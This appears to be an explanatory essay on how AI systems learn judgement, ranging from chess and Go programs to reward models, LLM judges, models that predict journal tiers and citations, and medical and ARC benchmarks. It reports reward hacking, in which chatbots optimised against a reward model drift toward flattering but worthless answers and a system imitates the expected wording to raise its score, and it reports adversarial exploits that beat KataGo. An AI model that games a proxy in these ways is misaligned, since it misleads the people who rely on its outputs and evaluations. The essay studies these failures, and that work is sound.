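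This preference is sensible, because giving up a queen is usually a terrible idea and a network trained on ordinary games should learn that. When the researchers ran Leela's training search on the overridden puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its tries went to the right move. Training on these positions would therefore have taught the network the solutions, but its training very probably never included them. The network applied a tendency that works in most games to rare positions where it fails.

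### Evaluating well and recommending well

Leela has a value function as well as a policy. In 97.0% of these puzzles, the value function rates the position after the right move higher than the position after the policy's move. A system can apparently rank the results of two options correctly and still recommend the worse one.

But at the puzzle position itself, the value function gives the player to move an average winning chance of only 21.6%. The average rises to 75.6% after the right move is played. The high evaluation is therefore available only once the move has been played or at least simulated.

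Part of the reason is what a value function measures. It estimates how the game will go if a player like Leela continues it, which isn't the same as how good the position is under perfect play. In symbols, the value of a position under a policy is

*V*(*s*) = Σ π(*m* | *s*) · *V*(*s* after *m*),

where π(*m* | *s*) is the policy's probability of playing the move *m*. Suppose one move wins for certain and all the others lose for certain. If the policy plays the winning move 20% of the time, the chance of winning is 20%, though a perfect player would be sure to win. Similarly, an adviser who says that an operation usually turns out well may be assuming that the patient will keep up months of exercises afterwards.

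Search largely closes the gap between evaluating and recommending by trying the options and comparing their ratings. Leela's policy alone solves none of the overridden puzzles, by definition. The program finds the right first move in 53.7% of them when it searches eight positions, 92.0% with 128, and 99.1% with 2,048. An adviser that makes recommendations in a single step might have the same weakness. If its assessments are sound, people could get a better answer by asking it to assess the likely result of each option separately.

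### When the evaluation itself is wrong

Wang and colleagues found positions that the Go program KataGo misjudges. They trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo. Human amateurs could defeat this opponent, yet it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even when KataGo searched enough to be stronger than any human.

A mistake about whether a group of stones was safe decided the games. In Go, a player captures a group by filling all the empty points next to it. KataGo would form a large ring-shaped group that the opponent was close to surrounding. A competent human could see the danger, but KataGo's value function typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, with no indication that the position was unusual. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

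Searching further helped only a little. KataGo lost 97.3% of the games with 4,096 steps of search per move, 82% with a million steps, and 72% with ten million, which can take more than an hour per move on good home equipment. The last two figures come from 50 games each. In the chess puzzles where search overrode the value function's initial rating, the search soon reached a position that the value function rated correctly. In Go, the value function kept misjudging the positions that the search reached, so the average of its ratings stayed wrong until the search came very close to the capture.

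Such a large error could survive training partly because a rare mistake adds little to the average penalty. Suppose one position in 100,000 contains a dangerous ring, and the network predicts a certain win where the player loses. The squared error for that position is (−1 − 1)² = 4, but it adds only 0.00004 to the average. Even that small penalty may never arise in self-play. If neither side recognises that the ring is in danger, the opponent doesn't try to capture it, and the game ends as the network predicted.

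Checking KataGo's judgement against another Go program's would not have been a reliable safeguard. The trained opponent won only a few per cent of its games against two other strong programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. But one of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the strategy from its games and used it to beat KataGo and Leela Zero without a computer's help. Other people later beat several leading programs with it. These programs had learned in similar ways and shared the weakness.

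KataGo's developer responded by starting a small fraction of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions with such rings. The original opponent then won none of its 50 games against one of the retrained networks. But after further training, the opponent won 47% of its games against a retrained network that searched 4,096 steps per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two others. A network from May 2024, given more than twice as much of the special training, still lost 56% of its games to a new opponent, even when it searched 65,536 steps per move. These games again involved rings, but larger and more elongated ones. An earlier network also lost to an opponent that exploited an unrelated mistake, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason.

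For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained an opponent, then retrained KataGo against it, and did this nine times. The final KataGo beat all the opponents it had met in training. But a new opponent, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train KataGo, won 81% of their games when KataGo searched 512 steps per move. To a human player, the new rings posed much the same problem as the old ones. KataGo had learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning what they had in common.

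The third defence tested whether the network's design caused the mistake. KataGo's network builds its view of the board from small neighbourhoods of points, which might make it hard to follow a large ring all the way round. The researchers trained a Go program to professional level with a transformer, which can connect distant points directly, but it made the same mistake. They now think the most likely cause is self-play, because a program that only plays against itself may not explore positions that both sides misunderstand.

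Their results date from 2024, so we can't infer from them whether the KataGo of 2026 still makes this mistake. Wang and colleagues think that much more training of this kind might eventually make it impractical to find new weaknesses. But the failures up to 2024 are striking because Go has exact rules, the programs were far better than any human, and the developers knew what kind of error they were trying to remove.

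### What games supply and advice usually lacks

AlphaZero could learn to evaluate positions because every game ended with a definite result, so training could reduce the error between the predicted result and the actual one. That error can't be calculated for a decision such as leaving a job, because there is no agreed result to compare with the prediction.

The search also depends on fixed rules. It can test a queen sacrifice because the rules determine exactly which position follows and which replies are legal. To test a decision to quit a job, a program would need a model of how the employer, the family and the job market would respond, and errors in that model would mislead the search as KataGo's faulty ratings did.

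AlphaZero also had practically unlimited practice, far more than any human adviser could get. For each game it learned, its training consisted of 700,000 updates of 4,096 positions each, or nearly 2.9 billion positions if none were repeated.

The same abundance of games helped people find the mistakes. Wang and colleagues could play KataGo more than a thousand times under the same conditions and count its losses. If an adviser were 99% confident but wrong about a rare kind of patient, nobody could replay those patients' lives to test the other choice, so the error might look like bad luck.

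## Can judgement be learned where there is no final score?

Advice about leaving a job has no final result to train on, so chatbot developers use people's preferences between answers instead. They show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They then use many of these choices to train a reward model to score answers.

### How choices become scores

If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two answers, the usual formula for the probability that a person prefers A is

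P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A score difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. Adding 10 to every score would not change these probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

Training works much as it did for the hospital's formula. When a person chooses A, the penalty is −ln σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)). If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the penalty is 0.31 when the person chooses A and 1.31 when they choose B. If 73% of people choose A, a difference of 1 gives the lowest average penalty, so training moves the scores towards that difference. Like a game program's value function, the reward model condenses many examples into one number, but this number predicts a person's choice rather than a game's result.

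The score difference measures how consistently people choose one answer over another, not how much better it is. If 99% of people prefer an answer without spelling mistakes to the same answer with them, the score difference is ln(99/1) = 4.6. Suppose only 60% prefer an answer that warns of a dangerous drug interaction to the same answer without the warning, because the rest don't see why it matters. That difference is ln(60/40) = 0.4, so correct spelling raises the score about 11 times as much as the warning does.

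### Optimising against the scores

Asking people to rate every answer a chatbot writes during training would be far too slow, so the reward model scores the answers instead. An algorithm then adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, which trains a system on rewards for its own outputs instead of on examples to copy.

The reward model is only a proxy for what people prefer, and too much optimisation against it can make the answers worse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, attributes the standard demonstration to Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023). They optimised against one reward model and measured quality with a stronger one. Scores from the first model kept rising, but scores from the stronger model eventually fell.

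This can happen even when the reward model is nearly always right. Suppose it scores 99% of a chatbot's answers correctly, on a scale from 0 to 1 with every value equally likely. The other 1% are worthless but very flattering, and the reward model scores them above all the rest. A single answer has an average true quality of 0.50. If the chatbot writes ten answers and delivers the one with the highest score, the average rises to 0.82. With 100 answers it falls to 0.36, because there is a 63% chance that at least one of them is worthless, and a worthless answer is then the one delivered. With 1,000, nearly every delivered answer is worthless, even though the average score from the reward model has kept rising.

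*Chasing the Tail* (2025) reaches a general version of this conclusion mathematically. It finds that over-optimisation comes mainly from errors among the highest-scoring answers, and that a reward model that ranks the best answers correctly is good enough to guide training. Some errors do no harm, and *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so quality needn't rise and then fall in the familiar way.

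Overall figures can also fail to show the damage. *CriticHack* (2026) studied simulated robots trained against a reward model that judges their behaviour visually. The robots' overall success rate rose while one kind of failure became more common. The researchers measured both from the simulator's state, not the reward. Similarly, a chatbot's average rating could improve because it gave most patients better advice, even if it gave a few patients dangerous advice more often.

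One common safeguard subtracts a penalty of β · ln(π/π₀) from an answer's score, where π is the probability that the chatbot now gives the answer, π₀ is the probability before this training, and β is a constant. If an answer has become ten times as likely, the penalty is 2.3β. This keeps the chatbot near the kinds of answer that people compared, but limits how much it can improve. Developers can also collect fresh human choices and retrain the reward model. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

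### What language-model judges respond to

Developers also use language models in place of the human raters, so it matters what the models' verdicts depend on. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with maths problems, where the right verdict is known. Each judge model saw two answers by other models and decided whether both, one or neither was correct. The best judge overall was right 90% of the time on school problems and 61% on competition problems.

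The judges tended to favour the stronger model's answer even when it was wrong. When only the weaker model had answered correctly, their accuracy was often below 20%. Stephan and his co-authors suspected that stronger models write more convincingly. They trained simple classifiers on word frequencies or on sequences of parts of speech, such as a noun followed by a verb, and these predicted the judges' verdicts correctly about 70–75% of the time.

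This doesn't show that style caused 70–75% of the verdicts. Correct answers may differ in style from wrong ones, so a judge that checked every step could still be partly predictable from style. A classifier could also do fairly well by always predicting the most common verdict. The models are now two years old.

More recent work gives more direct evidence, though it measures different things. *Optimizing the Score* describes a 2026 experiment by Wahi, in which a change to a system's instructions raised its score for giving well-aligned rationales from 23.1% to 80.0%. The score rose because the system had begun to imitate the expected wording. It had become no more precise at identifying defects.

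The order of the options can also matter. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two scientific papers had more citations, showing each pair in both orders. A model got credit only if it was right both times, so independent random guesses would score 25%. Before training on this task, the smallest model scored 5.3%, which suggests that its answers depended mostly on the order. After training, it scored 61.9%. A much larger model from the same family scored 63.5% without this training, so the weakness varies greatly between models.

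Length is another cue. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, reports that people tend to prefer longer answers and that reward models learn the same preference. Longer answers may often be more complete, so the cue can work well until developers optimise a chatbot for it and the chatbot starts padding its answers. Many evaluations now correct for length.

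### Learning from what journals published

A quick choice between two chatbot answers is a rather shallow form of human judgement. Academic journals judge more slowly, and their decisions are on record. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, tested whether models could learn from these decisions to judge research ideas. Individual reviewers agree only slightly more than chance would predict. But journals combine thousands of their verdicts over decades, and Gong and colleagues argue that the resulting record contains a consistent standard that no single reviewer could put into words.

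The researchers sorted the journals in eight social sciences into four tiers: exceptional, strong, fair and limited. A language model then turned published articles into research pitches of 120 to 150 words, leaving out the results, the authors and the journal. The task was to name the journal's tier from the pitch. Each tier had the same number of pitches, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

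For each field, the researchers fine-tuned language models on 2,094 to 5,593 pitches labelled with their tiers. The models learned to output only the label, without reasoning. The test pitches came from articles published after June 2025, and none appeared in the fine-tuning data.

In management, the best fine-tuned model judged 59.2% of the 120 test pitches correctly. Eleven of the most capable general models of March 2026 averaged 31.1%, and the best reached 38.8%. Forty-eight journal editors and editorial board members averaged 36.2% individually, and their majority vote was right 41.6% of the time, excluding 31 pitches with tied votes.

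The small number of expert ratings, about three per pitch, probably doesn't explain why the experts trailed the model, since 174 junior researchers supplied about 21 ratings per pitch and their majority vote reached only 40.8%. A more serious problem with the comparison is that people and models faced different tasks. The survey asked people to rate the quality of the idea, while the fine-tuned model had been trained on 4,479 pitches labelled with the tier each ended up in. An expert who rightly admired an idea from a minor journal would have been marked wrong.

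The general models did badly partly because they rated pitches too generously. Six of the 11 put no pitches in the lowest tier, and one put 87% of the pitches in the same tier. The experts had a related problem. They roughly agreed on which ideas were better but drew the boundaries between tiers in different places.

When the researchers instead asked which of two pitches came from the higher tier, the gap was much smaller. A fine-tuned model chose correctly in 84.3% of 300 pairs, compared with 76.0% for the same model before fine-tuning and 74.0–78.7% for three of the general models. So the general models could already rank pitches fairly well by this standard. Much of what fine-tuning added in the four-tier test was probably knowledge of where the boundaries between tiers lie.

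### Differences between fields, confidence and transfer

Fine-tuning helped in every field, but by very different amounts. For each field, the table compares the best fine-tuned model with the best model that was not fine-tuned.

| Field | Best fine-tuned model | Best model without fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 85.5% | 33.5% |
| Economics | 69.5% | 44.5% |
| Communication | 67.5% | 31.5% |
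| Sociology | 65.5% | 31.9% |
| Management | 59.2% | 38.8% |
| Political science | 58.5% | 35.0% |
| Business and finance | 55.5% | 33.5% |
| Public administration | 55.0% | 30.0% |

Gong and colleagues suggest that some fields have clearer publishing conventions and sharper boundaries between tiers, which would make the tiers easier to predict. They haven't measured this independently.

The fine-tuned models were more confident when they were right than when wrong, in all eight fields. On the 10% of pitches where they were most confident, their average accuracy was 94.6%. A journal could therefore use a model for easy cases and send uncertain ones to people. In management, the experts' confidence had no reliable relation to whether they were right.

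A model's confidence can rank its answers well and still be wrong as a probability. Expected calibration error measures the average gap between a model's confidence and its actual accuracy. For the best-calibrated of the three model types used in every field, it averaged 0.092, or about nine percentage points. The most accurate management model was also the worst calibrated, with an error of 0.358. It was right 59% of the time, so if it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 95%.

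Learning from one field carried over poorly to others. The models fine-tuned on management averaged between 32.4% and 37.9% on the other seven fields, which is above chance but close to what a good general model scores without fine-tuning. The largest model lost the least accuracy, both in other fields and on shorter pitches. When the researchers cut the pitches to 40 to 60 words, its accuracy in management fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, while a smaller model's fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. The smaller model had evidently learned to rely on details that the shorter pitches left out.

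Standards also change over time. A model trained on management articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on the recent pitches, while the same kind of model trained on recent articles scored 58.3%. The model trained on older articles predicted "exceptional" about 50% too often, which Gong and colleagues attribute to top journals becoming harder to get into. It also had about a quarter fewer training examples, which may explain some of the difference in scores.

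### Does reasoning help?

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and training them with reinforcement learning has worked very well in maths and programming. Gong and colleagues tried the same approach on the management pitches. It reached 40.3%, compared with 55.0–59.2% for models trained to give the label directly. They infer that this kind of judgement is tacit, so examples convey it better than explicit reasoning does.

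The comparison doesn't quite support that conclusion, because the two methods had different targets. The reinforcement learning gave a reward of 1 for the right tier and 0.3 for a neighbouring one. Suppose a model gives a pitch a 40% chance of being exceptional, 30% of being strong and 30% of being fair. "Exceptional" is the most likely answer, with an expected reward of 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.49. But "strong" has a neighbour on each side, so its expected reward is higher, at 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51. The training therefore favoured middle tiers when the model was unsure, while the test counted only exact matches.

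Tong and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train models that write out their reasoning. They collected 720,341 pairs of papers, each from the same field and period, and used citations to decide which paper in a pair had done better. A model received a reward of 1 for choosing the more cited paper and 0 otherwise. Training raised their best model's accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7%. Written reasoning evidently doesn't prevent a model from learning to make this kind of judgement, at least when it is rewarded for the same thing it is tested on.

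### Learning from citations

The general models did much better on citations than on journal tiers. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking reached 81.6% without special training, only 11 pairs in 1,000 behind the best trained model, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In computer science it was ahead, with 87.5% against 83.5%. The task was easier in one respect, because the models had to compare two papers rather than place one on a scale. They were also asked directly which paper had more citations, so they didn't have to guess what "exceptional" meant.

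The trained model generalised further than Gong's models did. It chose correctly in 83.1% of pairs from 2025, after its training period. Training only on computer science still improved accuracy in mathematics and physics, though accuracy in physics reached only 70.9%, compared with 81.2% after training on all fields. The model trained on citations also chose the paper with the better review scores in 88.5% of pairs submitted to a machine-learning conference, up from 76.8% before training. Reviewers score these papers before most citations arrive, so the model had learned something that both reviewers and later authors reward.

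Tong and colleagues then used a trained judge as the reward model for a second system, which wrote several ideas for follow-up work to a given published paper. The judge compared every idea with every other, and each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. The larger version's ideas after training beat its ideas from before training in 81.5% of cases.

But the referees in that contest were three other language models. If they share the judge's weaknesses, ideas that exploit those weaknesses would score well with all four. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has carried out the ideas, so the ideas' impact is unknown. Training against an untrained judge also produced a win rate of 73.0%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on what the judge had learned from citations.

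### When researchers disagree

Journal tiers and citations each produce a single rating for a whole community. But two good researchers may want to pursue different ideas, just as two patients with the same odds can rightly make different choices about an operation. A reward model fitted to everyone's choices can't represent these differences. If half the people strongly prefer A and the other half strongly prefer B, the model gives A and B the same score, as it would if everyone were indifferent.

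*Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to learn individual researchers' preferences. The system first scores each proposal on six criteria, including novelty, generality and depth, and these scores are the same for every researcher. It then estimates how heavily a particular researcher weights each criterion, and may add rules for special cases.

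Suppose proposal A scores one point higher than B on novelty and one point lower on generality. A researcher who gives novelty a weight of 2 and generality a weight of 1 prefers A, since 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1. Another with the opposite weights prefers B by the same margin, even though both agree on the scores. Fan and colleagues found researchers who made opposite choices between the same proposals.

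Seven researchers in quantum computing each made 15 comparisons for the system to learn from and 10 more to test it. The system scored 0.693. A score of 1 would mean predicting every choice correctly with the two options presented in both orders, and choices the researchers felt sure about counted for more. A general language model given the 15 comparisons in its instructions scored 0.479.

Most of this success had little to do with individual taste. The system started with a general model of what people in the field prefer, which scored 0.680 before it learned anything about a particular researcher. Learning individual tastes added 0.013, or about one of the 70 test comparisons. A panel of language models, rather than researchers, supplied the preferences used to train the general model. The study gives good evidence that researchers' tastes differ, but hardly any evidence that 15 comparisons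 are enough to learn them.

### Quality or prestige?

All these systems predict people's choices. Whether they have learned good judgement depends on whether those choices reflect quality. Journal tiers and citations show what a community rewarded, including work it favoured because of fashion or by mistake.

Gong and colleagues argue that their models learned more than surface cues. Models without fine-tuning stayed near chance, although their training data probably included plenty of text about journal rankings. Gong and colleagues reason that these models would have picked up surface cues if such cues were enough to reveal the tier. But a model may be able to detect a cue without having learned which tier it goes with, and fine-tuning provides that information.

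A model could often name the right journal tier for a psychology pitch by noticing that it describes a review, or that it concerns religion or infants, without considering whether the idea is any good. The top tier includes *Psychological Bulletin* and the *Annual Review of Psychology*, which mostly publish reviews of earlier research. The bottom tier includes *Ecopsychology*, *Psychology of Religion and Spirituality* and the *Journal of Reproductive and Infant Psychology*. These shortcuts may partly explain why psychology had the highest accuracy. The researchers flagged the review journals for separate checks.

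The researchers had also seen general models do something similar. When the instructions named the journals in each tier, the models often listed journals in their reasoning and matched pitches to them by topic and style, so the researchers excluded those instructions from the main comparison. Fine-tuned models output only a label, so there is no written reasoning that could reveal the same shortcut.

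Gong and colleagues also note that a strong idea can end up in a weak journal because of poor execution or an unsympathetic reviewer, and they argue that such noise affects every system in the comparison equally. That is true of random noise, but not of systematic bias. If editors favour a fashionable topic, a model trained on their decisions becomes more accurate by learning that preference, while an expert who disregards the fashion becomes less accurate. Some of the model's 17.6-point lead over the experts could therefore come from reproducing the editors' mistakes.

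The researchers call the tiers only a proxy for merit. They warn that models may inherit a bias towards safe, incremental work, and propose using the models only to sort submissions before people review them. This is reasonable for predicting what journals will accept, but riskier for finding ideas that journals wrongly reject.

To test some rival explanations, Tong and colleagues compared papers linked to the same professor, which largely removes differences in reputation, and papers on closely matched topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 points in these tests, so the authors' fame and the broad topic can't explain everything the models learned. A fashionable method or a confidently written abstract still could, and the researchers accept that their controls can't remove every bias in citations.

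An easy first test would be to train a simple classifier on only the topic, method and article type. If it predicted journal tiers nearly as well as the fine-tuned language models, their accuracy would be poor evidence of taste. Researchers could also rewrite pitches from minor journals in the style of top ones without changing the ideas. A model that judges ideas should rate both versions the same.

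Researchers could separate quality from prestige, though, only by carrying out ideas that the two measures rank differently. They could collect several hundred proposals that nobody has yet pursued, rank them with both the fine-tuned model and the simple classifier, and pick pairs that the two rank in opposite order. They would then assign these proposals at random to comparable teams with equal budgets. Other laboratories would repeat the studies, and assessors who knew neither the rankings nor the teams would compare the results. If the proposals that the fine-tuned model ranked higher did better, the model would have learned something about quality beyond those signs of prestige.

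Such an experiment would take years. Using old papers would be faster, because we already know which famous findings failed when others repeated them, but a language model's training corpus may include reports of those failures. Even in the full experiment, assessors would still have to judge whether a result was worth finding out, because repeating a study can only show whether the result is true.

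## How far does learning from a corpus carry over to new cases?

Famous old findings are a weak test of a language model's judgement, because the model may have memorised whether they held up. A person's question about whether to have an operation or leave a job is a new case, because no text in the training corpus describes exactly that person's situation. The model can give good advice only if something it learned from the corpus also applies to that situation.

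### What next-word training rewards

For a passage of *T* tokens, training minimises the cross-entropy loss

*L* = −(1/*T*) Σ ln *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁),

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token *x*ₜ on the basis of the tokens before it. This is the same penalty as in the hospital example, averaged over tokens.

The loss depends only on the probabilities the model assigns to the text, not on how it arrived at them. Suppose the corpus contains the line "(7 − 4) × 7 = 21" and the model gives 21 a probability of 0.9. The loss on 21 is the same whether the model memorised the line, learned to subtract and then multiply, or picked up a surface cue, which it could do if nearly all the sums ending in "× 7" in the corpus equal 21. But on (8 − 3) × 7, memorising the line doesn't help, a model relying on the cue would still answer 21, and a model that learned the procedure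 would answer 35.

Learning a procedure is often more efficient than memorising individual sums, because a procedure lowers the loss on many sums at once. But no procedure yields the height of Mount Everest, so a model has to memorise it. The same training can therefore produce both memories and procedures, and a low average loss doesn't show which of them produced a given answer.

### Two rules that fit the same records

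The same problem arises when a model learns priorities. Suppose a hospital trains a model on records of which emergency patients its staff treated first. Each patient has a severity from 0 to 10, and the model computes

score = *w* × severity + (1 − *w*) × age/10.

The model puts the sickest patients first if *w* is 1 and the oldest first if *w* is 0. In this hospital's records, the sickest patients were also the oldest: a 30-year-old with a severity of 3, a 50-year-old with 5, and an 80-year-old with 8. These patients score 3, 5 and 8 whatever *w* is. Every value of *w* therefore fits the records equally well, and training leaves *w* at its random starting value. Held-out records wouldn't reveal the problem because they have the same pattern, and adding any number of similar records wouldn't fix it.

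Then a gravely ill 20-year-old, with a severity of 9, arrives at the same time as a 70-year-old with a severity of 4. If *w* is 1, their scores are 9 and 4, and the formula used for reward models gives a 99.3% probability of treating the young patient first. If *w* is 0, the scores are 2 and 7, and the model gives the same probability of treating the older patient first. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits several rules without showing which is right. A single record of staff treating such a young patient first would push *w* upwards in this simple model. In a large network, a rare kind of case may have too little effect on training, as happened with the rings that Go programs misjudged.

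The young patient's risk of dying without immediate treatment is a factual matter, and doctors can check a forecast of it against what happens to similar patients. A model that forecasts this risk well for this unfamiliar kind of patient has generalised in skill. Whether the young patient should be treated first is an evaluative question. Almost everyone would agree on the answer in this case, but in harder cases people disagree, and there may be no agreed answer to check a verdict against. A model could generalise well in skill but badly in evaluation.

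### Tracing answers back to the training corpus

One way to tell memory from procedure is to find out which training documents an answer depends on. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this for two models from the AI company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. The obvious method is to delete a document, retrain the model and see whether the answer changes, but nobody can afford to retrain a large model for every document. They instead estimated the effect with influence functions, a technique from statistics. The influence of a document *x* on an answer is

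*I*(*x*) = −∇*f*(θ)ᵀ **H**⁻¹ ∇*L*(*x*, θ),

where θ stands for the model's parameters and *f* is the log probability of the answer. The gradient ∇*L*, with the minus sign, gives the direction in which extra training on the document would push the parameters. The matrix **H** describes how strongly the loss on the rest of the corpus resists a push in each direction. The gradient ∇*f* then converts the resulting shift into a change in the answer's log probability. An influence of 1 would make the answer about 2.7 times as likely.

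Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple maths questions, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. The researchers then estimated how much each of 5 million documents influenced each answer. For factual questions, the answer appeared in at least one of the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% of the time with the larger one, whose questions were more obscure. For maths questions, the researchers found the answer in the top 500 only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one, even though the answers to many of the steps appeared elsewhere in the 5 million documents.

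The documents that most influenced answers to maths questions tended to show how to do the calculation. Code or equations for finding a slope appeared among the 100 most influential documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question tended to influence the answers to the others, even though the numbers were different. Answers to different factual questions mostly depended on different documents.

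This is fairly good evidence that the models had learned a procedure, but it relies on many approximations. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which applies the technique to grammar, cautions that in neural networks a document's score measures how the model responds when that document is given more weight, and doesn't directly predict what would happen if it were removed. Ruis and colleagues did find that removing influential documents from a fine-tuning set and retraining lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. But they examined only a sample of the corpus, so a rare document outside it could have contained the exact answer. They think this is unlikely for such simple sums, and control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning mostly didn't show the same pattern.

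Experiments that change the training itself avoid some of these problems. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that language models learned better from ordinary text, code and mathematics when they were first trained on abstract data that required following a procedure but had no subject matter. Some of what a model learns from a corpus therefore appears to be separable from the topics the corpus covers.

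Ruis and her co-authors found narrow transfer. Documents had similar effects on questions of the same type, but mostly not on maths questions of different types. Every maths question also had one right answer, so the study concerns skill rather than evaluative judgement. Researchers could use the same method to test whether a model's advice about leaving a job depends more on documents that recommend leaving or on documents that work through a similar choice.

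### Altering familiar problems

An easier test is to change a familiar question so that the remembered answer is wrong. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam, and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". If the right response had been to reassure the patient, for example, the model now had to reject the three remaining options. A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct for 68 of the questions, and six models answered both versions of those 68.

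| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

Scores fell least for the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. With only 68 questions, the figures are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek-R1's drop is 2.7 to 18.9 points.

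Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons should do equally well on both versions, because the clinical reasoning is the same. But the altered version is harder even for someone who has never seen the original. A student who is unsure can often pick the best of four options without knowing whether it is right. In the altered version, the student must also decide that the best of the other three isn't good enough. Similarly, general language models could rank research pitches fairly well but were poor at placing them in absolute tiers. No doctors took the altered test, so we can't tell how much their scores would have fallen. The drops in the models' scores show that their success depended on the form of the question, but don't show that they had memorised the answers.

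Newer models are still sensitive to such changes. In *ReMedQA*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on seven versions of each medical question. One version used the same replacement as Bedi's team. Others changed the labels or the position of the correct option, asked for the three wrong options, or removed the options. Many models that scored well on the standard version did not answer consistently across all seven, and models specialised in medicine were no more robust than general ones.

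Some large models even chose the right option more than half the time when the researchers hid the question, compared with 25% for random guessing. Cocchieri and colleagues attribute this to statistical patterns in the options, which would be a pure surface cue. Memory may also contribute. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) showed models only the answer options and asked them to write the missing question. The best models produced a matching question about a quarter of the time. A model that recovered a quarter of the questions, answered those correctly and guessed the rest would score 44%. The two studies used different models, but the comparison suggests that recovering the question could explain much of the success but probably not all of it.

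Nananukul and Kejriwal tested 14 models in September 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The best two scored 94.7% on MedQA, compared with 87% for human experts. The researchers then removed the answer options from all 2,576 questions in three sets and graded the models' free answers. The average score of the 12 main models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and the two models specialised in medicine dropped the most.

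Part of this drop probably has nothing to do with medical knowledge, because some questions make no sense without their options. When Cocchieri's team rewrote questions to work without options, they could convert only about 3,000 of the 4,183 from MedMCQA, one of the same sets. If the same proportion holds for the 1,000 MedMCQA questions that Nananukul and Kejriwal used, about 280 were unsuitable, or 11% of all the questions in their study. That could explain around a third of the 31-point drop. The unsuitable questions may also explain why every model in their study did worse without options, while smaller models in Cocchieri's often did better.

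The reconstruction test also gives a rough idea of how much memory helps. Models were more accurate on the questions they could reconstruct than on the rest, by an average of 7.4 points with the answer options and 14.5 points without them. But for every model, most of the questions it answered correctly were ones it couldn't reconstruct, and these made up 55.9% to 71.0% of all questions. Nananukul and Kejriwal acknowledge that a model may reconstruct a question by inference, and that failing to do so doesn't prove the question was new to it. Still, the results fit a mixture of memory, cues from the options and real medical knowledge better than they fit memory alone.

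Medical exams include questions about what a doctor should do, but the examiners have already settled the answers. The patients with chronic pain who rated their lives at 70 and 85 would be unsuitable for such an exam because the right choice differs between them. These tests therefore measure whether a model can find an agreed answer when the wording changes. Good advice requires that ability, but the tests don't show how the model would weigh one patient's pain against the risk of paralysis.

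### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

Exam questions have circulated online for years, so a stronger test of skill uses new kinds of problems. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that tests machine intelligence, built such a test in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The test consists of simple turn-based games with no instructions. A player has to explore, work out how the game responds and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. The games avoid language and specialist knowledge, and people can solve all of them. The score also depends on how few actions a player takes compared with the median for people who completed the same level.

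When the test appeared in March 2026, every leading AI model scored below 1%. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Claude Opus 4.6's success on one game did not transfer to another. The model scored 97.1% on a game for which people had written a special harness (the software that connects a model to the game) and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The harness contained strategies that its makers had worked out, so the high score mostly reflected human generalisation.

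Some of the poor results had a simpler cause. A model that loses its reasoning between moves may fail at a game whose rules it has already worked out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game when it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of that game.

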